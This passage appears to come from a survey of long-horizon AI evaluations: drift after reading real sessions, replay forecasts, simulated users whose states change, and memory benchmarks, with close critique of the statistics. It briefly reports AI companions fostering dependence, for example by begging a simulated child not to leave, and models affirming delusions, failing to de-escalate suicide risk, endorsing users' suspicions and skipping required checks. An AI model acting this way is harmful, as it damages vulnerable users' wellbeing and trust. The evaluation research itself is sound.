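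Any long text might affect a model's answers, so the researchers also asked each question after meaningless filler of the same length and structure:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The gap was at least 0.3 points in 17 of the 23 models. Models from the same company can differ widely, with a gap of 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1. The main changes were in how the models answered and how readily they expressed preferences. Their answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, stayed the same, and they still identified themselves correctly.

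Models also followed some practical instructions less reliably. When the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction, four Anthropic models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. But real context helped models continue the same programming task, presumably because it contained the relevant files and errors.

The change appeared early in the session and did not build up. It was present after the first step in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by step 25 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all 57 sessions, it was there at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Context compaction made little difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 compactions. Shuffled messages and text from unrelated sessions produced similar shifts. Reading real work of almost any kind seems to change a model's manner at once, so the word "drift"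 fits only loosely.

This does not rule out slower changes. The models normally read a window of about 30,000 characters rather than the whole session, so changes that depend on the full history could be missed. A repeat with the complete text found a change of 0.01 points from start to end, but the 95% confidence interval, −0.17 to 0.18, was wide enough to include a change as large as the average gap of 0.165 in the 57-session study, which used Claude Sonnet 5.

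That average also depends on the grader. Five graders from different model families gave values between −0.116 and 0.166, with a combined estimate of 0.037. Differences between models are more reliable, because every grader ranked the strong drifters above the weak ones. Among models the researchers added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and close to zero for GPT-6.

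A short reminder restored the model's usual manner. It said that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of answering with a bare command. In Claude Sonnet 5, the reminder raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. An exchange with the same structure, but about converting units, raised it to 2.00, so about a third of the improvement may come from any fresh, orderly exchange. The reminder also told the model to disclaim preferences, which is what the grader rewarded. Its success shows that models follow a recent instruction, which an operator can use, but not that the earlier text had stopped influencing them. The effect lasted about 100 more messages, and nobody tested it over days.

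### The user who never reacts

Neither design lets the person respond to the new model, so both break the feedback loop between user and AI. In Deployment Simulation, the test ends with the new model's reply. In ContextEcho, the researchers discard the copy after one answer, and most of the 23 models read a history that another model had helped to write.

Suppose 2% of users' messages in the recorded conversations voice a suspicion about colleagues, and the old model endorses 10% of these suspicions while the new one endorses 15%. Replaying the conversations would predict that the new model endorses a suspicion in 2% × 15% = 0.3% of its replies. But if users return to the subject after the model endorses their suspicions, such messages might grow to 3% of the total once the new model is in use. The actual rate would then be 0.45%, and the forecast would be too low by a third, even if the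 software and graders made no errors.

OpenAI responds that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments, though it adds that longer simulations may still become important for realism. The paper gives no figures for these experiments, so it is unclear how many turns they covered or how realistic the simulated users were. A simulated user who reacts wrongly could add as much error as leaving out users' reactions does. Small improvements would also have been hard to detect while software faults caused most of the largest errors.

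The split between the two sources of error is better evidence on this point. The actual rates for GPT-5.4 come from the second and third weeks after its release, when users had had some time to adapt, yet changed conversations account for at most about a 2.5-fold error for any of the 20 faults. One reply per conversation may well be enough to forecast how common such faults will be across all users in the first three weeks after a similar model replaces another.

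That doesn't show what happens over months of use, or whether a small group of people changes greatly, which an average over all traffic would hide. Replay predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, the tracked fault most closely tied to repeated use, but the actual rate was three times the forecast. Changed conversations explain at most a factor of 2.5, so the software must have contributed, but users' reactions to the new model may have contributed too. OpenAI could investigate this by calculating the error from changed conversations separately for people in their first week with a new model and people in their tenth.

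## Simulated users whose state changes from day to day

Unlike the people in a replayed conversation, a simulated user can react to the new model, because a language model writes each of the user's messages after reading the AI's latest reply. In a test that spans weeks, the effects of one day also have to carry over to the next, and a persona alone doesn't do this because its text stays the same. Several research teams therefore give the simulated user a psychological state, usually a set of numbers for qualities such as loneliness or trust, and update the numbers after each day or message.

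In the feedback loop between user and AI, these updates replace g, the rule by which a reply changes the person. The designers have to write the update rule themselves or leave it to a language model, so how the user changes over a simulated month is partly an assumption of the test.

### One simulated day

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed system of this kind, called TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge). It tests AI companions on simulated users aged 3 to 29.

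Each user starts as a persona with a background, core beliefs, a way of speaking, an attachment style and an opening scene. TSJ covers 24 risks, six for each of four age groups, and has three personas per risk, one each with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability. One risk is that a child aged 3 to 6 comes to believe the AI is alive.

The state for that risk includes animistic thinking (treating objects as living things), separation anxiety and craving for attachment, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The most vulnerable persona starts with high values and the least vulnerable with low ones. Each morning, a language model turns these values into an inner monologue that contains no numbers. The model that plays the child receives only this monologue.

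Another model then drafts three possible events for the day. Some event templates tempt the AI into the risky behavior and others are everyday scenes, mixed in a fixed ratio. The software keeps a running total for each event, which grows at its own rate with random jolts, and picks the first event whose total reaches a threshold. Half the time, each event's rate depends on how strongly it appeals to the character's feelings, minus the character's caution. Otherwise the rates are random.

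A model writes short factual notes about each day's conversation. The next day, the software retrieves the three most relevant notes and gives them to the simulated child, the event writer and the AI under test. The tested AI therefore relies on TSJ's notes for memory, not on any commercial product's memory feature.

The child and the AI then talk for at most seven turns. The AI plays a product that suits the age group, such as "Sister Lucy", a confidante for adolescents. Afterwards, a model called the director reads the conversation and decides how far each part of the state has moved:

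new value = old value + change, with a change of at most 0.2 up or down and a result between 0 and 1

If separation anxiety stands at 0.5 and the AI begs the child not to leave, the director can raise it to at most 0.7. This cap prevents a complete change overnight, but a variable can still go from 0 to 1 in five days, which would be very fast for most of the traits involved.

A grader based on GPT-4.1 scores the AI's conduct each day from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent). If a child offers the AI a hamburger, thanking the child for the delicious meal earns a 1, and explaining kindly that robots run on electricity earns a 3. On 100 conversations, the grader agreed well with the consensus of three experts (weighted kappa 0.79). When a day scores 0 or 1, the grader also searches for earlier replies that may have led to the problem and takes one point off the days they occurred.

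### What the 432 trials found

Shen and colleagues tested six models on all 24 risks with all three personas, for a total of 432 trials of 30 days each. GPT-5 had the highest average score and DeepSeek-V3 the lowest. The weakest results were for users aged 19 to 29, with whom the models averaged 1.92 for encouraging independence and 2.06 for encouraging contact with other people. These averages are probably the study's most useful result, because they hold whether or not anything changed during the month.

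The comparison between age groups is less reliable. Users aged 19 to 29 had the lowest average (2.64), followed by those aged 3 to 6 (2.91), while the two age groups between them both averaged 3.17. But GPT-4o played the users in both low-scoring groups and other models played the rest, so the difference may come from the model playing the user as much as from the user's age.

On average, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B scored lower with moderately vulnerable personas than with highly vulnerable ones. On intimacy with adolescents, all six models scored lower with the moderately vulnerable persona than with either of the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that open distress triggers a model's safeguards but gradual testing of boundaries does not. That is plausible, and a good reason to test with more than obvious crises. However, each combination of model, risk and persona ran only once, and all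 six models were tested with the same moderately vulnerable adolescent. Something else about that persona, such as its opening scene, could explain the result.

The evidence for change over time comes mainly from one measure. For each trial, Shen and colleagues average the daily scores up to a given day and check whether the average is at least as high as the day 1 score. The share of trials that pass is 100% on day 1 by definition. By day 30, it had fallen to between 37.5% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 55.6% (GPT-4o), depending on the model. The researchers conclude that short tests systematically underestimate the risks.

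With 72 trials per model, those two figures correspond to 27 and 40 trials. A chi-squared test that treats the trials as independent gives p ≈ 0.32 on all six models' counts, so chance alone could produce differences this large.

The researchers also report that the estimate of risk becomes stable only after about 20 days, or 140 turns. After day 20, the share of passing trials fell by another 1.39 percentage points, or six trials out of 432. But they measured the remaining decline only up to day 30, when the simulation ended, so it had to reach zero by then. The share might have kept falling in a longer simulation. The 140 turns are 20 days multiplied by the daily maximum of seven, and since that maximum never varied, the study can't show whether the number of turns or the number of days matters.

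### A curve that falls without drift

The share of passing trials would fall even if the AI behaved no differently on day 30 than on day 1. Suppose each day independently scores 4 with probability p and 2 otherwise, because some events are harder to handle than others. A trial that starts with a 2 always passes, since its running average can't go below 2. The chance of such a start is 1 − p. A trial that starts with a 4 passes only as long as every later day also scores 4, and the chance of t such days in a row is pᵗ. Therefore:

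expected share on day t = (1 − p) + pᵗ

For p = 0.6, this gives:

| Day | Expected share of passing trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 30 | 40% |

The result for day 30 lies within the reported range of 37.5% to 55.6%. The example's average score of 3.2 is also similar to the study's. If p is instead 0.49, to match the average of about 2.97 across the four age groups, the expected share on day 30 is 51%, compared with an actual average of 47% across the six models.

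The measure is flawed because it compares an average with a single day. When a trial starts unusually well, more typical days pull the running average down. A trial that starts with the maximum score of 4 fails on its first imperfect day and can never pass again. On day 30, the measure depends only on whether day 1 was better than the trial's 30-day average, which would be true of many trials even if day 1 were no different from other days.

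The model without drift also offers another explanation for the study's finding about delayed risk. The share of passing trials fell more gradually for the least vulnerable personas but ended lowest, which Shen and colleagues interpret as risk that takes longer to appear. These personas also drew the safest replies, which correspond to a higher p in the model, and a higher p produces the same pattern. With p = 0.8, 71% of trials pass on day 3 and 20% on day 30, compared with 62.5% and 50% for p = 0.5.

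The age groups fit the same pattern. Adolescents, whose risks supposedly build up most over time, had one of the two highest average scores, and users aged 19 to 29 had the lowest average score and the least apparent decline. But the simple model predicts larger gaps between the groups than the study found, and it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 had both the lowest average score and one of the steepest apparent declines.

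The models may well have become less safe as the simulated relationships deepened, but this measure can't distinguish such drift from ordinary variation between days.

### Tests that could tell

The daily scores from the 432 trials would allow better tests. One is to shuffle the order of the days within each trial thousands of times and recalculate the curve each time. The shuffled curves show what to expect if order doesn't matter. If the real curve lies below nearly all of them, the early days really were safer.

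A fitted slope would measure the size of the decline. If daily scores vary as much as in the example with p = 0.6, and the days are independent, 432 trials of 30 days give 80% power to detect an average fall of about 0.08 points over the month. That is very small on a scale from 0 to 4, so a slope near zero would be strong evidence against any large general decline.

Researchers could also use several baseline days, for example by comparing the average score for days 1 to 5 with the average for days 26 to 30. Without drift, scores should rise in as many trials as they fall. A baseline of several days also depends less on the opening scene, which may be easier or harder than what follows. All three tests should use the scores before the grader's deductions, because the deductions lower only days before a failure and could hide a real decline.

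A confirmed decline could mean that the AI became less careful or that the simulated user became harder to handle. To find out which, researchers could give a message from day 25 to a copy of the AI with no history. They could also run the same personas with an AI that gives safe, prewritten replies, to see how much the user's state changes on its own.

The second check matters because simulated users can drift too. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues had models play people with different degrees of ADHD in 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. The models' descriptions of themselves stayed stable, but observers saw the persona fade from their behavior. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) reports a decline of this kind in unscripted educational conversations but not in scripted ones. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites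 an experiment in which Llama 2 70B, talking to a copy of itself, drifted from its persona within eight rounds.

TSJ's short conversations and new monologue each morning probably limit this fading. But its state variables resemble the self-descriptions in the ADHD study, so the child's separation anxiety could still be recorded as 0.8 when the child's messages no longer show it.

### States that change with every message

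TSJ changes its users once a day, while *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) changes its simulated patients after every message in therapy for alcohol use disorder. Each patient has ten scores from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and confidence in staying sober. The model that plays the patient interprets the therapist's message in light of the patient's beliefs. It then adjusts the scores, writes down a reason and picks a way of coping before it replies. For example, a patient who feels beyond help might take advice to stop drinking altogether as an impossible demand, and the hopelessness score might rise from 4 to 5.

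Between sessions, a model writes a diary of the patient's week and adjusts the scores again. It also decides whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse or a suicide attempt, and how much the therapy was to blame. In 369 sessions with 15 patient personas and six AI systems, the failures included affirming delusions and not de-escalating suicide risk. Anyone can check these replies in the transcripts, but the simulated relapses are weaker evidence because a language model decided how the therapy affected the patient.

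*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) uses a separate model call to rewrite the user's state after each exchange. The instructions in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) let emotions respond to the current turn but allow beliefs and values to change only slowly and for good reason. This seems sensible for a test lasting weeks, where a single irritating reply should not alter the simulated user's outlook. *AnnaAgent* (2025), a simulated counseling client, combines emotions inferred from the conversation with random changes, but the paper calls its coordination of memory across sessions rudimentary.

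### Users modeled on real people's posts

A simulated user can also change without any explicit state. For *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues built each simulated user by giving a model five Reddit posts by one person and telling it to continue in that person's style. They chose 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and a comparison group who didn't discuss mental health. The posts date from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Each simulated user then talked to GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns.

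A classifier scored the language from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled posts in the forums on delusion-related experiences. The score rose by about 0.02 per turn for users based on those forums and fell by about 0.013 per turn in the comparison group. The rise can't have been steady throughout, because with GPT-5 a straight line with the reported average and slope would exceed the maximum of 1 before the conversation ended.

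The more informative result came when the researchers told the AI the user's current score before each reply. The score then fell by about 0.02 per turn instead of rising. The kind of simulated user stayed the same, so the AI's replies probably caused the difference. But a simulated user may just pick up the vocabulary of the replies, which would lower the score without any equivalent of a change in belief. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that two language models may also reinforce each other, and they describe the conversations as stress tests.

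Their simulated users sound like particular people, but their goals don't develop and nothing happens to them between messages. All the change happens within a single conversation, so the experiment tests behavior over many turns rather than over weeks.

### Networks of thoughts, feelings and habits

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) models a person as a network of situations, thoughts, emotions, behaviors and bodily sensations, with links showing which of these trigger or strengthen others. Unlike a list of separate scores, the network can show feedback loops. For example, anxiety may lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes the anxiety worse.

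One model, the Observer, infers the network from a description of the person, and another, the Actor, speaks as that person. Between 1% and 16% of the links start out hidden, meaning the person doesn't yet recognize or mention them, but a question in the conversation can bring them out. The researchers trained the Actor by having the Observer reconstruct the network from finished conversations and rewarding conversations whose reconstructed network matched the original. The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases.

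Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed SimAI and three other simulated patients. They gave SimAI the highest rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, but rated its consistency in the role at 3.87, compared with 4.47 for the best alternative. Richer behavior may look less consistent to someone who has written the patient's profile, as these interviewers had.

Li and colleagues also used 42 simulated users to test how models respond to signs of psychosis after a long conversation. GPT-4o showed the highest risk and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, with Gemini 3 Pro between them. The researchers supplied much of the conversation in advance, so the test shows how the models continue a troubling exchange, not how they would have entered one. The network stays the same while different parts of it become active, so it can represent a person opening up but not one acquiring a new habit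 over several months.

### Lives with events of their own

*LifeSim* (2026), by Duan, Huang and Wei, concentrates on what happens outside the chat. It uses a belief-desire-intention model, in which people form intentions from what they believe and want. The software takes times and places from 3,374 real movement records and adds the weather. It then retrieves nine things the user might want at that moment, ranks them by how well they fit the person and the situation, and picks one at random, with about a 63% chance of choosing the top-ranked one. During the conversation, the simulated user remembers what the assistant has said and reacts badly to repetition.

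The benchmark has 120 users with ten events each. In single events, GPT-5 scored 76.9 out of 100 for meeting needs that users stated and 48.9 for needs they only implied. Graders and human raters disagreed about how much the user's memory adds to realism. Without memory, the graders' rating of how well users matched their profiles fell from 96.0 to 86.0. The human raters, who saw a smaller sample, lowered theirs only from 95.3 to 94.4.

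In LifeSim's test of long histories, one model played the users and another played the assistant through the earlier events. The assistants under test took over only for the last event, for at most three turns. They could not have caused anything in the user's past, so this part of LifeSim is closer to a fixed history.

*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by simulating a world that ten characters share for 60 days. Each character's background and personality are fixed, but their goals, plans, interests and knowledge change. For example, if an experiment fails, the researcher who ran it changes the next day's plan, while a colleague reacts only after hearing the news. Some consequences are delayed, so an agreement to travel next week leads to a trip the following week.

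In early runs, the characters finished long projects implausibly fast because the model tended to write happy outcomes. Gong and colleagues therefore have it write several outcomes for each action, from good to bad, and choose one at random. When they removed the random choice for 14 days, the share of actions that didn't go as intended fell from 49% to 19%. A simulated user without setbacks would be a poor test of an assistant, since people often ask for help when something has gone wrong.

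Only 22.3% of E2Sim's actions were near-duplicates of others, compared with 60.5% to 73.5% for four simpler methods. But each method ran once, and the same model wrote and judged the actions. The scores measure whether the story is coherent, not whether real people live like this. Coherence can even improve when characters have fewer projects. When the researchers stopped characters from forming new long-term goals, consistency rose from 53.6 to 58.5, although 30% of the characters' time slots in the second week had no active project.

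The systems differ most in whether the tested AI can influence the user's later life:

| System | What carries the user's state | Time covered | Can the tested AI change later days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Numbers and notes on past days | 30 days | Yes |
| Steenstra and colleagues | Ten scores and a weekly diary | Several weekly sessions | Yes |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Five old posts and the conversation so far | One conversation | There are none |
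| Li and colleagues | A network with hidden links | One long conversation, partly written in advance | There are none |
| Duan and colleagues | Beliefs, preferences, memories and emotions | Ten events | No, another assistant produced the history |
| Gong and colleagues | Goals, plans and a shared world | 60 days | No AI assistant takes part |

### Users who never leave

All of TSJ's simulated users came back for 30 days, however the AI treated them. Real users often stop, as most participants in the Replika trial did once nobody paid them to continue. If a real child would have lost interest on day 5, the remaining 25 days simulate a relationship that would already have ended. Steenstra and colleagues do include dropping out of therapy as a possible outcome. In *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user decides after each reply whether to leave. It abandoned between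 1.6% and 4.7% of conversations, depending on which of the seven assistants it was using.

Letting simulated users quit would make a month-long test more realistic, but it would bring back the problem of attrition. The users who remained on day 30 would be those who got on well with the AI or had become too attached to leave. Researchers can address this in a simulation, though not in a trial with people, by copying a user's state at the moment of quitting, letting one copy leave and making the other stay, and comparing what happens to the two.

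## Benchmarks built on scripted histories of many sessions

A scripted history fixes the user's whole past before the test begins, so researchers can ask every AI the same questions. This is harder with a simulated user who reacts to every reply, because each AI ends up with a different history.

To build a benchmark of this kind, researchers first use a program to generate a timeline of facts and preferences, with the dates on which they change. A language model then writes the sessions in which the user reveals them. Finally, the researchers ask the tested AI for something that depends on the current version of a fact or preference.

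The program keeps a record of what is true of the user on every date, so nobody has to read months of text to find the right answer. Every AI gets the same past, and researchers can rerun the test at little expense whenever a new model appears. The tests measure memory (recovering what the user said) and updating (working out what is still true).

### One item from week 2 to week 20

Suppose the timeline includes a preference for running before work that changes in week 9 to running in the late afternoon.

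In week 2, the user asks for a training plan and says she loves running at 6:30 a.m., before work. In week 9, she asks how to sleep during the day. She has started night shifts at a hospital, goes straight to bed when she gets home at 8 a.m., and wakes at 3 p.m. She doesn't mention running in that session. Dozens of sessions on other subjects come before and after that one. In week 20, she asks the AI to put three runs in her calendar.

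| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 6:30 a.m., before work | Failure to update: the AI recalled week 2 but did not apply week 9 |
| 12:30 p.m., in the lunch break | Forgetting: the time fits neither her old life nor her new one |
| 4:30 p.m., after waking and before the shift | Correct use of the current preference |

The detail about going straight to bed is necessary because, without it, a run on the way home would be just as sensible. One answer still proves little, because an AI that guesses will sometimes pick 6:30 a.m., and so will an AI that remembers week 2 but has forgotten the night shifts. To separate these causes, researchers need many items and further tests, such as showing the AI only the sessions from weeks 2 and 9.

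The wording of the question also matters. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later event makes an earlier fact out of date without anyone saying so, and tests each with three kinds of question. For the runner, these would be a direct question about whether she still runs before work, a request for a breakfast plan "since" she runs every morning, and an ordinary request for a running schedule. When the change followed indirectly from another fact, as it does here, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 69% of direct questions, 14% of questions that assumed the old fact, and 55% of ordinary requests. It was still the best of the existing models tested, scoring 55.2% over all the scenarios, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.4.

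The 14% probably overstates the problem. A user who mentions her morning runs in week 20 may have started running again, and she knows her own habits better than the AI does. Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the AI is expected to conclude that the user has moved, though the user could be on holiday.

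### Separating the two failures at scale

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) has 4,245 items of this kind for 360 simulated users. Each history covers six months in about 4,300 turns, roughly the length of a 400-page book. The generator links related preferences, so one event, such as a promotion, can change two to five of them. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences.

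Each item offers five possible replies to the user. If the user's preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies fits the old preference. A model whose errors were spread evenly would choose that reply in 25% of its wrong answers, so a higher share suggests that the model is still using the old preference.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models, at 52.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2% and GPT-5 13.5%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. This removed questions with giveaway answers, but it also favored questions whose correct reply looks unattractive. When the researchers required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models but don't show how often an assistant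 would get a real user's preferences wrong.

The evidence for a separate updating failure is consistent but modest. All 25 models scored lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the averages were 25.1% and 27.9%, so most errors had nothing to do with change. The old preference made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with 25% expected by chance. The excess came mainly from items written by OpenAI's o3, where the share was 38.2%. For items written by Gemini 3 Flash, more than half of the benchmark, it was 24.6%. The looser filter gave a share of 54.3%, so the strict filter may hide part of the effect. A better baseline than 25% would be how often models choose the old reply without seeing any history, since it may be the most appealing wrong answer.

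A further test with newer models is more informative. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 200 items in three forms:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant months didn't help, so the models were not just losing the facts in a long text. Stating the change in preference did help, so they had often failed to infer it from the event. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the items wrong when the user had stated the new preference outright, which neither forgetting nor a missed inference explains.

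Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the items. In the paper's example, a restaurant owner who used to like stories when she was upset now prefers step-by-step plans. On the eve of a debate she asks for a "confidence jolt", and one of the replies counted as wrong is a list of quick confidence tips, which seems like a good answer. In a check on 60 items, three people read the conversation about the event and chose the user's new preference from five descriptions. The majority agreed with the generator on 86.7% of items. This shows that people can usually infer the change, but their task was easier than that of the models, which had to choose between complete replies.

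### How often events change preferences

A generator also has to change users' preferences at a realistic rate. To estimate this rate, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. At each of seven surveys, participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they rated the same six again. After 17.5% of events, between two and five ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The researchers therefore gave each simulated life event a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences.

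The measured rate depends heavily on the cutoff, falling from 45.7% for moves of at least two points to 6.6% for moves of at least four. Ratings also vary when nothing has happened, and the estimate doesn't subtract that variation. The researchers left out events that participants had delayed or cancelled, although these could have served as a comparison. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40. The study is still a better basis for a simulation than a guess, and few other benchmarks of this kind have any human data on how fast preferences change.

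### Keeping, finding and dropping information

Many assistants use a memory system to retrieve relevant parts of the history instead of reading all of it. This often fails for indirect changes because the request and the relevant conversation share few words, as with a request to schedule runs and a conversation about sleeping during the day. In HorizonBench, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of items, below the 22.1% expected from picking at random. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about ten points lower on changed preferences when it used this search instead of the full history.

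*EvalMem* (2026) divides such errors further by checking whether the system stored a fact, whether it retrieved the fact, and whether the model could answer once it had the evidence. Across seven memory systems tested on LoCoMo, an older benchmark, retrieval problems affected 22.1% of questions, storage problems 7.7%, and problems with using the evidence 6.5%. If the evaluator fails to find a stored fact, it will look as if the system never saved it. A simple search missed 29.8% of stored facts, and a more thorough one missed 4.4%. Most LoCoMo questions are about things the user said, so better retrieval would help there more than in HorizonBench, where the user never states the change when discussing the event.

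An assistant should also stop using information that is out of date. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, test this with Memora, a benchmark with weekly, monthly and quarterly histories for ten personas. It has 600 questions, which ask the AI to recall information, reason from it or recommend something. Graders check which current facts a reply includes and which outdated ones it avoids:

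score = share of current facts included − w × share of outdated facts used

Here w is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts checked, and the score can't fall below zero. If a question has three current facts and one outdated one, a reply that includes all four scores 1 − ¼ = 0.75, though it would get full marks on a test of recall alone. A reply that mentions none of them scores zero, so an AI can't do well by staying vague.

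The table shows scores out of 100 for the weekly and quarterly histories. A-Mem and LangMem are memory systems that used the older GPT-4o mini to write their answers. The other three are plain models, without extra reasoning, that read as much of the history as would fit in their context windows.

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 → 23.4 | 54.8 → 53.4 | 4.7 → 1.0 |
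| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 → 21.3 | 43.6 → 44.0 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.4 → 17.3 | 45.1 → 52.6 | 6.7 → 4.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 → 40.8 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 2.0 → 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 → 39.1 | 48.9 → 33.9 | 30.0 → 11.0 |

The memory systems remembered much better than the plain models but lost much of their lead over the longer period. They also relied more on outdated facts as their stores grew. The penalty for using outdated facts rose from 18.2 points in the weekly histories to 29.5 in the quarterly ones, out of a possible 300 across the three tasks. For the plain models it fell from 32.6 to 17.8, but only because the older sessions no longer fit in their context, which left them less outdated information to misuse. Newer models have since replaced all three plain models.

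In a sample of errors by the best memory system for each task, outdated information caused 16 of 25 bad recommendations, so a system that never forgets could still recommend badly. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of 25 failures to remember and all 25 reasoning failures.

Uddin and colleagues regard Memora as a lower bound on the difficulty of real use, where changes are often less clear. But Memora is harder than most real use in the volume of conversation. Its quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions per persona, or about 22 a day, with nearly 16 turns in each. Few people use an assistant that much, so a system that fails on these histories might still handle three months of an ordinary user's conversations well.

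### Real changes of mind and unwarranted drift

Opinions are harder to track than running times, because an assistant should accept a change of mind without causing one. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) contains 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. Between sessions, the user may keep an opinion, change it because of new evidence or contradict an earlier statement. Other sessions contain no new evidence but could lead a model to infer a change that didn't happen. Human annotators recorded the user's opinions after every session.

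All seven tested models are old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When given relevant earlier sessions, GPT-4o was best at following evidence-based changes (0.83, against 0.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at resisting drift (0.81, against 0.61 for GPT-4o). The researchers conclude that models must trade one ability against the other.

Their figures don't support this. The two scores tend to rise together across the seven models, with a correlation of about 0.5, and GPT-4o is the main exception. The drift score is also flawed. It is 1 minus the agreement in direction between the change a model predicts and the change the annotators recorded, averaged over sessions without new evidence. The user's opinion should hardly move in those sessions. Every model gets a perfect 1 if it doesn't move at all, but if it moves slightly, a model that predicts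 the direction correctly scores close to 0. GPT-4o may have scored low because it tracked small changes well.

A simpler and more useful measure in the same study is how often a model revises its estimate of the user's opinion after new evidence, minus how often it does so without new evidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.42. Even this doesn't measure influence on the user, because the models only estimated opinions from finished transcripts.

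### A live session after a scripted past

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI a fixed history of sessions that people acted out in advance, then tests it in a live session. There, a simulated restaurant customer answers the AI's messages, and the AI can use 26 tools to search menus, make bookings or place orders. A careless booking therefore has consequences within the session, unlike a wrong choice in HorizonBench.

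The benchmark has 161 tasks, and the AI passes a task only if it leaves the database in the right state, satisfies the request and uses the expected tools. Each model attempted every task three times, which revealed inconsistency that a single attempt would not have shown. Gemma 4 31B, the best model overall, succeeded at least once on 78.3% of tasks but all three times on only 47.8%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 75.2% and 44.7%.

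The most common fault was skipping a check, such as whether the customer's membership was still valid, even though the models' instructions included a warning that old information might be out of date. Merin and colleagues suggest that the history gave the models false confidence about the present. Running the same tasks without the history would test this, since models may skip checks anyway. The pass rule is also strict, because an AI can fail for omitting a lookup even when the booking is correct.

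### What a fixed past leaves out

In most of these tests, another model or a person wrote the assistant's side of the history, so the tested AI doesn't face the consequences of its own earlier replies. It can face them when it talks with simulated users whose state changes in response to it, or when it runs a simulated business for a year.

Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMemGym*, scored the same assistants after conversations they had held themselves with a simulated user, and again after reading conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. Among ten memory setups based on one model, the best fell to fourth place when it read another model's conversations. The ranking of eight plain models hardly changed, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 0.269 to 0.204. Some of the setups' scores differ by only a few thousandths, so chance may explain some of the changes in their ranking. Still,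 a fixed history seems adequate for roughly ranking plain models and riskier for choosing a memory system, because memory systems depend on what the assistant asked and wrote down. Live conversation need not cost much more, since the simulated user cost about $0.17 per history, compared with about $13 to run GPT-4.1 as the tested assistant.

*EvalMem* includes a benchmark with a similar compromise. The simulated user's life and the test questions are the same for every system, but each system holds its own conversations with the user. The software tracks which facts the user has mentioned and makes the user bring up any missing ones before the session ends. The system answers the test questions without saving them, so the test doesn't alter its memory. However, the user's life follows the script regardless of what the system advises.

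Scripts also compress time. A plain model reads six months of history at once, whereas an assistant in real use would learn about the night shifts in week 9 and could ask then whether the user still wanted to run in the mornings. If it didn't ask and suggested a 6:30 a.m. run in week 10, she would probably correct it, and it might no longer be making the mistake by week 20. With a scripted history, the assistant gets no credit for asking and the user can't correct it. The test may therefore overstate how long an assistant would keep using an old preference with someone who speaks up, though not with someone who quietly ignores bad suggestions or stops using the assistant.

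## Agents running a simulated business for months

An agent running a simulated business, unlike an AI that reads a scripted history, is affected by its own earlier decisions. If it overpays for stock in March, it has less cash in April, and if it forgets which supplier cheated it, it may order from that supplier again in June. Researchers use these simulations to test whether an agent can pursue a goal sensibly over thousands of steps. No human user takes part, so the simulations can show how an agent's behavior changes over time but not how an AI changes a person.

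### A fixed calendar and a final balance

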